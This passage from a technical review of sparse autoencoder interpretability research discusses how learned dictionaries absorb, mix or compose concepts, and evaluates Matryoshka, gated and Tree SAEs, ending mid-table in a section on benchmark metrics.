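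Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so interactions between latents don't explain the side effects either. One possible reason for the side effects is that the latents that best detect a concept in the input are not the ones that best control the output, as earlier work cited by Mueller and colleagues found. Another is that the language model itself connects the concepts. If its later layers associate science with a neutral tone, steering a latent that represents only science would still change the sentiment.

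### When the network itself uses the correlations

The simulations of hedging and L0 used orthogonal atoms, so any overlap between learned atoms counted as an error. But Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that correlated data can lead a network to store concepts in overlapping directions.

They trained small autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network compresses the list f into m dimensions and reconstructs word i as

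ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the direction for word i and the sum runs over all the other words. This sum is called interference. In the account by Elhage and colleagues, interference is noise, so the network keeps the inner products small and uses the ReLU to remove what remains.

If words are correlated, interference between them can help reconstruct them. In the extreme case, two words always occur together and the network has one dimension for them. It can give both words the same direction, with a weight of 1/√2 each. When both are present, each word contributes ½ to its own reconstruction and ½ to the other's, so both are reconstructed perfectly, with a value of 1.

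The same holds for larger groups of words if the rank of their covariance matrix is at most m, the number of dimensions. A linear autoencoder can then reconstruct every word exactly by projecting onto the main directions of variation, because interference from the other words supplies the part of each word that its own direction misses. The total squared weight is m, compared with about one per word when each word is reconstructed on its own. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore favors overlapping directions.

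The trained networks followed this pattern when space was limited. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, similar to how the months co-occurred in the text. No two of these directions were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay.

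In an extreme case, the network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. On real passages, the R² was above 0.5, because words that usually occur with "Beatles" supplied most of the evidence. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained the word.

Suppose an SAE's atoms for hospital and nurse have a cosine of 0.2. Hedging could cause this overlap, or the network might store the two concepts that way. One could try to tell which by widening the dictionary, since overlap caused by missing latents should shrink, while overlap in the network should remain. Overlap could also mislead the proposed estimates of L0, which favor atoms with little overlap and so could favor the wrong setting if the true atoms overlap a lot.

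Correlation between concepts is less of a problem for the sparse uniqueness theorems of Peng and colleagues, because they require restricted isometry rather than orthogonal atoms. Restricted isometry still fails if the directions of correlated concepts are nearly linearly dependent, as they are for the two words that share a dimension.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Prieto and colleagues studied a simple autoencoder in which the same weights encode and decode, and the overlap decreased as they gave the network more dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether networks suppress interference or use it. Overlap also has sources other than correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative positions of US cities, using data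 in which no pair of cities was correlated, and its activations still contained a map of the country.

### Telling the causes apart

When a dictionary mixes two correlated concepts, the remedy depends on the cause.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when concepts always occur together, the data may lack the information that reconstruction needs to separate them. In that case, more latents or a different L0 won't help, but data in which the concepts occur separately may. Mueller and colleagues point out that a couple of such examples can be enough in theory, although an SAE may ignore examples that rare.

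When concepts mix because the dictionary has too few latents, the data can still separate them, and widening the dictionary should reduce the mixing. The two-latent control shows this most clearly. But widening also creates more opportunities for absorption where concepts are nested. SAEs for language models probably never have a latent for every concept, so they will always hedge to some extent.

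If the penalty or the limit on L0 is wrong, the mixing should change as we vary L0 at a fixed width. With a low L0, the latents for correlated concepts contain positive components of each other, and those for anticorrelated concepts contain negative components. A high L0 produces less regular mixtures and leaves more of the latents intact.

Even in simulations, correcting all three problems doesn't guarantee that an SAE will recover the true atoms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes simulations in two settings, with 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active per input. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and L0. Batch TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the atoms, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the settings. Since every SAE had the same width and target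 L0, the difference must come from the SAE's design or training.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) found a similar failure with nested concepts. None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary, and none merged parent and child, although merging is optimal in the two-concept case. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a true atom and its closest learned atom was only 0.5 to 0.7. The learned codes had about ten times as many active latents as the true codes, so part of the problem may be the same freedom an SAE has when its L0 is too high.

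## Do learned directions stand for single concepts or for combinations?

*City* and *capital* merge because one implies the other, and *hospital* and *nurse* mix because they are correlated. But a dictionary can also merge statistically independent concepts when they come in sets of alternatives, such as colors or shapes, and each input has only one from each set.

### Three colors and three shapes

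*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents colored shapes. Every input has one of three colors (red, green, blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A dictionary can have one atom for each color and one for each shape, or it can have one for each combination, such as *blue square*. Atoms that stand for combinations are called composed features.

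Suppose the six true atoms are orthogonal, all strengths are 1, and the nine combinations are equally likely. Both dictionaries then reconstruct every input exactly:

| Dictionary | Atoms | L0 per input | L1 per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

An SAE with at least nine latents therefore has a lower loss if it learns the combinations, however small the penalty. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't exclude either dictionary, because it allows a smaller dictionary to use twice as many atoms per input.

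Color and shape are independent in this example. A blue square occurs in 1/9 of inputs, which is the frequency of blue times the frequency of square. The problem arises because each input has exactly one color and one shape. If all six concepts were independent and each occurred in a third of inputs, the average input would still contain two of them. But only 20% of inputs would have exactly one color and one shape, and the nine combined atoms couldn't represent a color by itself.

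Independent subspace analysis would find the split between color and shape that the sparsity penalty obscures. After we subtract the mean, the three colors form a triangle in one plane and the three shapes form a triangle in another. Positions in the two planes are independent. Neither plane splits further, because two independent coordinates would produce a grid of at least four points, and each plane has only three.

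The six atoms are also ambiguous in the way exhaustive categories are, because the sum of the color strengths always equals the sum of the shape strengths. Inputs with a color but no shape would remove this ambiguity.

A single combined atom is exact only if the two strengths have a fixed ratio, but a nearly fixed ratio is enough for an L1 penalty to favor it. If blue has strength u and square has strength w, the best coefficient on (a_blue + a_square)/√2 leaves a squared error of (u − w)²/2. When u and w vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average error is 0.083, or 12.5% of the activation's average squared length. When they vary only between 0.9 and 1.1, the average error is 0.0033, and an L1 weight of about 0.006 is enough to give the combined atom a lower total loss than two separate atoms.

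A dictionary's size limits how many combinations of concepts can have their own latents. Five categories with ten values each contain 50 single concepts but form 100,000 combinations, which would fit in a dictionary with 131,072 latents. Adding a sixth category of the same size raises the number of combinations to a million, which would not fit. A real dictionary could at most have latents for some combinations, most plausibly those of concepts that often occur together.

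### Rare concepts and feature splitting

Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that learning combinations can also push other concepts out of the dictionary. Suppose an SAE has three latents and the data contain three concepts. Two of the concepts are common and often occur together in a roughly fixed ratio, and the third is rare. The SAE could learn one latent per concept, or it could learn one for each common concept on its own and one for the pair, leaving none for the rare concept.

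With orthogonal atoms and strengths of 1, using one combined atom for the common pair reduces the L1 penalty by about 0.59λ each time the pair occurs, where λ is the L1 weight. Leaving out the rare concept's atom increases the squared error by slightly less than 1 each time that concept occurs. At λ = 0.1, the combined atom gives a lower total loss if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the rare concept. At λ = 0.001, the pair must be more than about 1,700 times as common.

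A fourth latent would let an SAE represent everything, but only if the ratio is fixed. If the ratio varies, Till expects an SAE to use extra latents for the same pair at different ratios, which again leaves out the rare concept.

Till used this argument to reinterpret feature splitting. In a dictionary with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues had found one for "the" in mathematical prose. In a dictionary with 16,384, they found one for "the" mainly in complex analysis and another for "the" mainly in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network's own features are even more specific, and that small dictionaries summarise them. According to Till, the network may instead have separate features for "the", mathematics and topology, and the latents are sums of these features.

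Both accounts explain why related latents have similar directions, but Till's also implies how similar they should be. Two latents that share one of two equal, orthogonal parts have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and two that share two of three such parts have 0.67. If wider dictionaries learned combinations of more parts, related latents should become more similar as width increases.

### Toy networks

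*Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, 2024) cites toy experiments in which SAEs learned combinations from compositional data. In the simplest version, a network compresses two categories, each with two values, into two dimensions. It stores the two values of each category in opposite directions, so the four atoms form a cross.

In one data set, the two strengths in each input were always equal. Every activation then lay on a diagonal of the cross, and the SAEs mostly learned the diagonals. This looks like a failure only if we judge the SAEs by the labels used to generate the data. A reader argued that the diagonals were the real features of those activations, and the researchers agreed.

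In the other data set, the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, so the activations filled a square with sides parallel to the cross. Here the original atoms are a better answer, because ICA could identify them from the independent strengths. But the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. The L1 penalty explains this preference, because both sets of atoms need two active latents per input, but the average L1 is 1 for the original atoms and 0.94 for the diagonals.

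This result depends on the network storing the alternatives in opposite directions. If the four atoms were orthogonal, a dictionary with only the four combinations couldn't exactly reconstruct inputs with freely varying strengths.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

The activations at one layer may not be enough to determine which concepts the network uses. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A later layer might use *blue* and *square* separately, or respond only to blue squares. The earlier layer's activations could be the same in both cases.

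In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a critic pointed out that one could see the space's split into colors and shapes from the activations alone. The researchers agreed but replied that this doesn't show that the model uses the split.

They also didn't claim that SAEs always learn combinations. Suppose that color and shape each have nine values, and that three values of each are active at once. A dictionary with a separate atom for each of the 18 values then uses six atoms per input, while a dictionary with an atom for each of the 81 pairs uses nine. With k active values per category, the counts are 2k and k², so combinations are sparser only for k = 1.

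That count assumes that every pair present has an active latent. If all strengths are equal, three combined atoms that match each color with a different shape also reconstruct the input, but there are six ways to match them, and an SAE's simple encoder has no obvious way to pick one. The researchers' main point holds in either case. A model may use the 81 combinations because they are convenient for later computations, even if the 18 separate atoms are sparser.

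Another critic thought the distinction mattered less because, if everything red is either a red square or a red circle, the combined effects of those two latents on later layers cover the effect of *red*. This works if the analyst knows which latents to group, but it doesn't help with a red triangle if the SAE's training data contained none. The researchers acknowledged that theirs "is not a knockdown argument" against studying activations, and it includes no estimate of how often a dictionary and its model differ.

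### Latents that are active together

If latents stood for separate concepts, some might need to be read together. Clarke and colleagues looked for such groups in GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents and in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same token and compared this with the rate expected if the latents were independent. They then clustered the latents that co-occurred strongly.

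Most latents were in no cluster. Some clusters were compositional. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent responded to "some of" and another to "all of". Both were active on phrases with meanings in between, from "many of" to "almost all of", and their relative strengths tracked the meaning. In GPT-2, one latent identified the day of the week while another indicated whether the token included a space. Other clusters seemed to reflect ambiguity, such as different uses of the word "how".

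Clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAEs got wider. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests latents in wide SAEs can be interpreted one at a time, but learning latents for combinations of concepts would have the same effect. Latents for *blue* and *square* are active together on every blue square, while the nine latents for combinations are never active together. We therefore can't tell from a lack of co-occurrence whether a latent stands for one concept or two.

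Part of the decline is mechanical. The number of active latents in GPT-2 levelled off at about 30 per token. When that number is fixed, the average co-occurrence rate of a pair falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the dictionary's width, whatever the latents mean. The comparison with independent latents partly corrects for this.

### Are SAE latents canonical units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided into smaller parts). They tested whether SAEs find such a set, mostly using SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

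*SAE stitching* tests a smaller SAE for completeness by inserting latents from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the latents were sorted by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. The cutoff was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B, chosen by looking at which latents improved the reconstruction.

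Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Adding the 657 unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%.

This shows that the smaller SAE was incomplete, but it is only weak evidence about whether atomic concepts exist. If they do exist and outnumber the latents, a small dictionary has to leave some out.

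The latents above the cutoff are more relevant to composition. Replacing their counterparts in the smaller SAE with them almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some matched several latents in the smaller SAE, just as a latent for *blue square* would have a cosine of 0.71 with both *blue* and *square*. We would expect such matches if the larger SAE had combined the smaller SAE's latents, but correlated atoms in the network could also produce them.

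Leask and colleagues tested whether learned directions are atomic by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and was trained on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE, with about four latents active per direction. It decomposed the direction for "Albert Einstein" into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

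Given only the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's own description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often combinations of the latents that small SAEs learn.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the directions. The other 45% could contain what is specific to each concept. No list of general properties such as "German" and "scientist" separates Einstein from every other German scientist, and a meta-SAE with one latent for every 21 directions has too few latents to reserve one for Einstein.

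Absorption would produce a similar result. In the merged atom for *capital*, a meta-latent for *city* would account for half the squared length. The other half is the direction of *capital*, which may be an atomic concept. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that learned directions in this SAE share components, but weaker evidence that the concepts have no atoms of their own. The shared components could also come from the network itself, since networks sometimes store correlated concepts in overlapping directions.

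### Directions that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2026. Their recovery theorems imply that larger dictionaries should keep the most common atoms and add rarer ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model represents a whole text with one vector. They trained the SAEs on about 90 million texts from 13 data sets.

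A direction counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and no two directions sharing a match. At an SAE size of 4,096 directions, 72.6% of directions persisted through five doublings of width for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron.

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for our question, because an equal mixture of two orthogonal atoms has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them. Suppose a small SAE had the six atoms for colors and shapes, and a larger one had only the nine combinations. We could match all six atoms to different combinations, such as *blue* to *blue square* and *square* to *red square*. All six would then count as persistent, even though the larger SAE contained none of them.

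Matching by activations is more informative, because in the same example the activations of *blue* and *blue square* have a correlation of only 0.5. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted. Wholesale replacement of general latents by combinations can't explain this persistence.

The frequencies of the latents support this. Larger SAEs kept about as many common latents as smaller ones and added a long tail of rare ones, including when every SAE used the same number of latents per input. In *k*-means clustering, which assigns each input to one group, all the groups instead get smaller as their number grows.

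How much of the remaining disagreement comes from width? The Gemini SAEs with different random seeds give an estimate:

| Dictionary size | Matched by an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, changing only the seed removes almost half the matches, so width may account for few of the lost matches. At 512 latents, the directions barely depend on the seed, but many change as the dictionary grows. This fits the idea that very small dictionaries learn mixtures of concepts that are stable across seeds but split into separate directions in larger dictionaries.

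In simulations with known atoms, between 92% and 99% of latents persisted by activation, even with a stricter cutoff of 0.8, when the data had a suitable frequency distribution and the SAEs used the correct number of active latents. A much smaller share persisted in the SAEs for embedding models.

### The same directions from different data

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one made up only of data sets built from Wikipedia and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across pairs of collections. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and the share was usually close to zero.

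PCA is an easy baseline to beat because a small change in the data can rotate two directions a long way when their variances are nearly equal. But the baseline does show that a method won't necessarily return the same directions just because the collections are similar.

The loose cutoff is less of a concern here. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison after discarding every match in which either direction had another partner above 0.7. In the color example, this would eliminate all the matches, since each color could be matched with three combinations. The overlap they measured hardly changed, at 25% to 57%.

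Even so, a stable direction can still stand for a combination of concepts. A combination that is common in both collections could appear in both dictionaries, particularly if both SAEs use the same sparsity rule. Directions that were common in both collections were more likely to match. The recovery theorem predicts this, but we would also expect it if the directions stood for common combinations.

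The same limitation applies to a comparison between the two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE matched a Nemotron latent with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. The number rose to 27,000 when the threshold was lowered to 0.5, the correlation between *blue* and *blue square*.

### Parents that disappear and return

In the hierarchy of word prefixes, the general concept "begins with *a*" disappears and then returns as the Gemini SAEs grow. The percentages show how often the best latent for *a* was active on test words from four groups:

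| Dictionary size | Active latents per input | *ah* words | *ab* words | *ap* words | *as* words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row looks like absorption. At that size, *ab*, *ap* and *as* words have their own latents, and the general latent is mostly inactive on those words. It is still active on the *ah* words, which have no separate latent.

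Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call a molecular model, in which "molecules" are learned directions that mix several atoms. Their example is a family with a parent, *pet*, and two children, *cat* and *dog*. An SAE with one latent for the family learns mostly *pet*, with a little of each child:

(2a_pet + a_cat + a_dog)/√6

A sparse dictionary with two latents learns one for *pet* plus *cat* and another for *pet* plus *dog*, so no latent is active for all pets. A dictionary with three latents can learn *pet*, *cat* and *dog* separately.

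The third step works only if the strengths vary. With fixed strengths, the two merged atoms already reconstruct every cat and dog exactly, as the merged atom for *capital* did. The SAE must also be able to activate the parent and child together.

The last requirement seems to matter a lot. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at every width, the dip at intermediate widths disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from limiting L0 too tightly. The parent's return at large widths is therefore weak evidence that width alone restores it.

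### Which dictionary contains the mixtures?

The two groups disagree about which dictionaries contain the combinations. Leask and colleagues describe directions in a large SAE as combinations of directions from smaller ones, whereas Peng and colleagues treat the 131,072 directions of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms.

One of their examples is a latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE that responds to both the word "transform" and the Transformers films. They approximated its direction with a weighted sum of 17 directions from the largest SAE, which had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original. The largest weight, 0.68, was on a latent for the word itself. Latents for the films, for change and for electrical transformers had weights between 0.16 and 0.20.

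A good fit of this kind doesn't show which dictionary is more fundamental. We can build *blue square* from *blue* and *square*, but we can also write *blue* as a weighted sum of combinations if we allow negative weights. Choosing 17 terms from 131,072 also gives the fit a lot of flexibility. The better evidence here is that each latent in the large SAE responds to a narrower set of texts.

Changes in cosine are harder to explain by composition. Among the Gemini latents for words beginning with *a* and for two-letter prefixes starting with *a*, the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. If the latents in the wider SAE had more parts in common, the cosine should have risen.

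The disagreement may come largely from differences in L0. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied had an average L0 of 35 at 768 latents and 42 at 49,152, so width increased 64-fold while the number of active latents hardly changed. Peng and colleagues raised their limit on active latents from 32 to 128 as width increased, and the drop in cosines coincided with the rise from 64 to 128. An SAE benefits most from learning combinations when it has more latents but can't activate more of them at once.

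The models also differ. GPT-2's activations represent a token in its context, while an embedding represents a whole text, and concepts may combine differently in the two. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next. One could also retrain the 49,152-latent GPT-2 SAE at several higher values of L0 and train a meta-SAE on each version. If the tight limit on L0 caused the composition, the meta-SAE should explain less of the variance as L0 rises, at least until L0 is high enough to cause mixing itself.

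## Can built-in hierarchy or interventions restore the lost directions?

A higher L0 weakens the incentive to merge concepts, but it doesn't determine the direction of a nested concept. The atom for *capital* can still be a_capital − λa_city for any λ above −1, with a *city* coefficient of 1 + λ on capitals. Determining λ requires either an assumption that selects one value or data in which the two concepts vary separately. Several recent SAE designs build in an assumption about hierarchy, while causal representation learning tries to get the separate variation from interventions.

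### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains the first m₁ latents, the next contains the first m₂, and so on. The loss adds up their errors:

‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖²

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. A limit on active latents or an L1 penalty keeps the codes sparse. Because the early latents have to reconstruct every input without the later ones, they tend to represent general concepts.

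For city and capital, suppose the first level has one latent, for *city*, and the second level adds one for *capital*. The table gives averages per token:

| | True atoms | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, first level | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Squared error, second level | 0 | 0 |
| L1, both levels together | 0.220 | 0.188 |

With the true atoms, the first level's reconstruction lacks only a_capital, on the 2% of tokens with capitals. With full absorption, the *city* latent is inactive on those tokens, so the reconstruction also lacks a_city. Absorption therefore adds 0.02 to the error and reduces L1 by 0.032, so it lowers the loss only if the L1 weight exceeds about 0.63, whereas any positive weight was enough in an ordinary SAE.

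The nested loss also determines λ. Let κ be the cosine between a_city and a_capital. On a capital, the first level can only use a_city, and the error is lowest when its coefficient is the projection of the activation onto a_city, 1 + κ. The *city* coefficient is 1 + λ, so the loss is lowest at λ = κ. The learned atom for *capital* is then a_capital − κa_city, which is perpendicular to a_city.

The learned atom is a_capital if the true atoms are orthogonal, but its cosine with a_capital is only 0.87 if the true atoms have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. A Matryoshka SAE therefore adds the assumption that a specific concept contributes a direction perpendicular to its parent's.

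*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* first tests the design on a tree of concepts in 20 dimensions, where each child occurs only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parents' latents were inactive when a child was present. In the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active, and the learned atoms matched the true ones except for small contributions from other concepts. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers steered the Matryoshka SAE toward the true L0 of 1.23 and describe no such control for the ordinary one.

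The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a general latent for female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for both names, and its general latent still responded to them.

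The Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents and five levels, the smallest with 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, they had the much lower absorption rate reported earlier and needed one latent per first letter on average, while batch TopK SAEs needed three. They explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for batch TopK SAEs, and took about 50% longer to train.

Chanin objects that the inner levels will hedge because they have fewer latents than there are concepts. The smallest level used for Gemma-2-2B has 2,048 latents, well within the range of widths where hedging was strong.

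The running example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the *city* latent has the atom a_city + h·a_capital and an activation of 1 on every city. Alone, the first level has its lowest error at h = 0.2. At the second level, the *capital* latent can correct the capitals, but nothing corrects the ordinary cities, so this level favors h = 0. The total error is

0.16h² + 0.02(1 − h)²

which is lowest at h ≈ 0.11, a tilt of about 6 degrees. With five levels, h would be 0.05 if the *capital* latent entered at the second level and 0.17 if it entered only at the last. If the parent has several children, its atom contains a little of each, and each child's atom has to cancel the parts that belong to its siblings.

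The nested loss thus determines the child's direction but slightly disturbs the parent's, which the ordinary cities had already determined. This trade-off is probably worthwhile when the parent is common and its children are rare.

### Latents that need an active parent

Another design builds the hierarchy into the architecture. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a gated SAE with a main dictionary and a small separate dictionary for each main latent. For each input, the SAE keeps the k largest main latents, opens only their small dictionaries, and keeps the largest few latents in each. The reconstruction is the sum of the contributions from all the kept latents, so a child latent can contribute only if its parent is active.

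For city and capital, the gate forbids the code (0, 1) and so rules out full absorption, but it allows every λ above −1. At λ = −0.99, the *city* latent is active on capitals with a strength of only 0.01, and the child's atom is nearly a_city + a_capital. The gate therefore requires the parent to be active whenever the child is, but it does not determine the child's direction.

The rule for choosing children can also create a new ambiguity. If the SAE activates one child for every active parent, even an ordinary city gets a child latent, which in effect means *other city*. The children then cover every case, so if strengths are fixed, the parent's direction also becomes ambiguous, as it was for exhaustive categories.

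Hill and colleagues applied the gated SAE to representations from an image classifier that had been given labels for broad concepts only. On computer-generated kitchen scenes, the SAE had to find ingredients, such as apples, and then varieties, such as red apples. They trained a new classifier on the concepts it found and compared the predictions with the withheld labels. The average ROC-AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

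These averages are higher because they exclude discovered concepts that matched no withheld label with a score above 0.7. They also measure only whether the concepts are detected in the right images, which is the part of the problem the gate addresses.

### False parents

Researchers often look for hierarchies in a trained SAE by checking *activation coverage*, the share of inputs activating a child latent that also activate its parent. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that unrelated latents can also have high coverage.

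One of their examples is a latent that was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning. It appeared to be the parent of many specific latents because they were active only on tokens where it was also active. Another example is a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children responded to narrower kinds of time expression, but a third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The third appeared to be a child because the time latent was also weakly active on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero.

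Cao and colleagues therefore add a *reconstruction condition*. They train a linear probe to detect when the child is active and treat the probe's direction, d*, as the direction of the child's whole concept. The score for a pair is the lower of two cosines:

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

The score is high only if both learned atoms point partly along d*, so a parent unrelated to the child's concept gets a low score. The two time latents passed this test, and the political latent failed it.

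The condition filters out false pairs but doesn't determine λ. In the running example, suppose d* is the difference between the average capital and the average of all other tokens. It then points along 0.92a_city + a_capital. The true pair's score is 0.68, the parent's cosine, which is the lower of the two. Every λ from −1 to 0 gives the same score, because turning the child's atom toward the parent's raises only the child's cosine. At λ = 1, the score falls to 0.04.

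The result also depends on the choice of probe. A probe that separates capitals from the other tokens by the widest possible margin would point along a_capital alone, so the true parent would have a cosine of zero with the probe and the true pair would fail.

The Tree SAE combines a gate with a nested loss. It arranges its latents in layers and assigns each latent at most one parent, from an earlier layer. The gate sets a latent's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive, and the nested loss trains each layer, together with those before it, to reconstruct the input. During training, the algorithm reassigns children that have stopped activating, giving more of them to parents that are often active or leave large errors. According to the argument for the Matryoshka loss, the nested loss rather than the gate pushes a child's atom to be perpendicular to its parent's.

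Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was better. They also sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted the pairs in which both atoms were among the five closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had far more such pairs than the other designs.

This count is weak evidence of recovery because it is based on the two properties that Tree SAE training is meant to produce. It does show that the training had its intended effect, though not completely. The false parents described above came from Tree SAEs, and the design leaves many latents permanently inactive.

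### A benchmark with known atoms

Synthetic data allow a more direct test. In SynthSAEBench, the benchmark from the first section, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. The hierarchies are 128 trees that extend three levels below the root, with four children for each parent concept. An average input contains 34 concepts. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of concepts. The researchers trained five SAE designs at L0 settings from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each.

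Matryoshka SAEs detected the concepts best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, and their atoms were also the closest to the true ones, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what is left of the activation, had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both concept detection and closeness to the true atoms. No SAE came close to supervised classifiers, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts.

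An SAE can detect concepts accurately even when its learned directions are far from the true ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same benchmark. For almost all of them, a classifier that used at most 16 latents could detect single common concepts with more than 99% accuracy. But the average cosine between learned atoms and their matched true atoms ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79, and even 0.79 corresponds to an angle of 38 degrees.

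The Matryoshka SAE's lead may not show that it can recover lost directions, because the benchmark suits its design in two ways. First, the benchmark's atoms are random and nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about ±0.04 between a typical parent and child, so the perpendicular atom that the nested loss favors is almost the same as the true one. Second, a child's strength is proportional to its parent's, apart from random variation of typically about 9%. This is close to the case of tied amplitudes, where ordinary SAEs absorb most strongly.

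The result shows that the Matryoshka assumption helps when it is true, but not whether it is true of language models, where nobody knows the angle between a concept and its parent. SynthSAEBench lets users change any part of the data, so one could give every child a cosine of 0.5 with its parent and train the SAEs again. If the Matryoshka SAE recovers directions only by making children perpendicular to their parents, the cosine between its atoms for child concepts and the true directions should be at most about 0.87, however well it detects the concepts.

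Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the depth of the trees, the correlations or the frequencies of the concepts, so nesting may not be the only reason for it. Part of the advantage may come from learning common concepts first.

### Whether common metrics track recovery

For real language models, researchers have to rely on indirect metrics. The case for Matryoshka SAEs rested partly on two from SAEBench:

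- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as one profession. It then compares the damage to this classifier with the damage to those for other classes.

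Chanin built versions of these metrics for the synthetic benchmark and calculated how well they ranked the 35 SAEs. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the average cosine between learned and true atoms. The first row is for *sparse probing*, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. Here, the classifier has to detect combinations of common and rare concepts.

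| Metric | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
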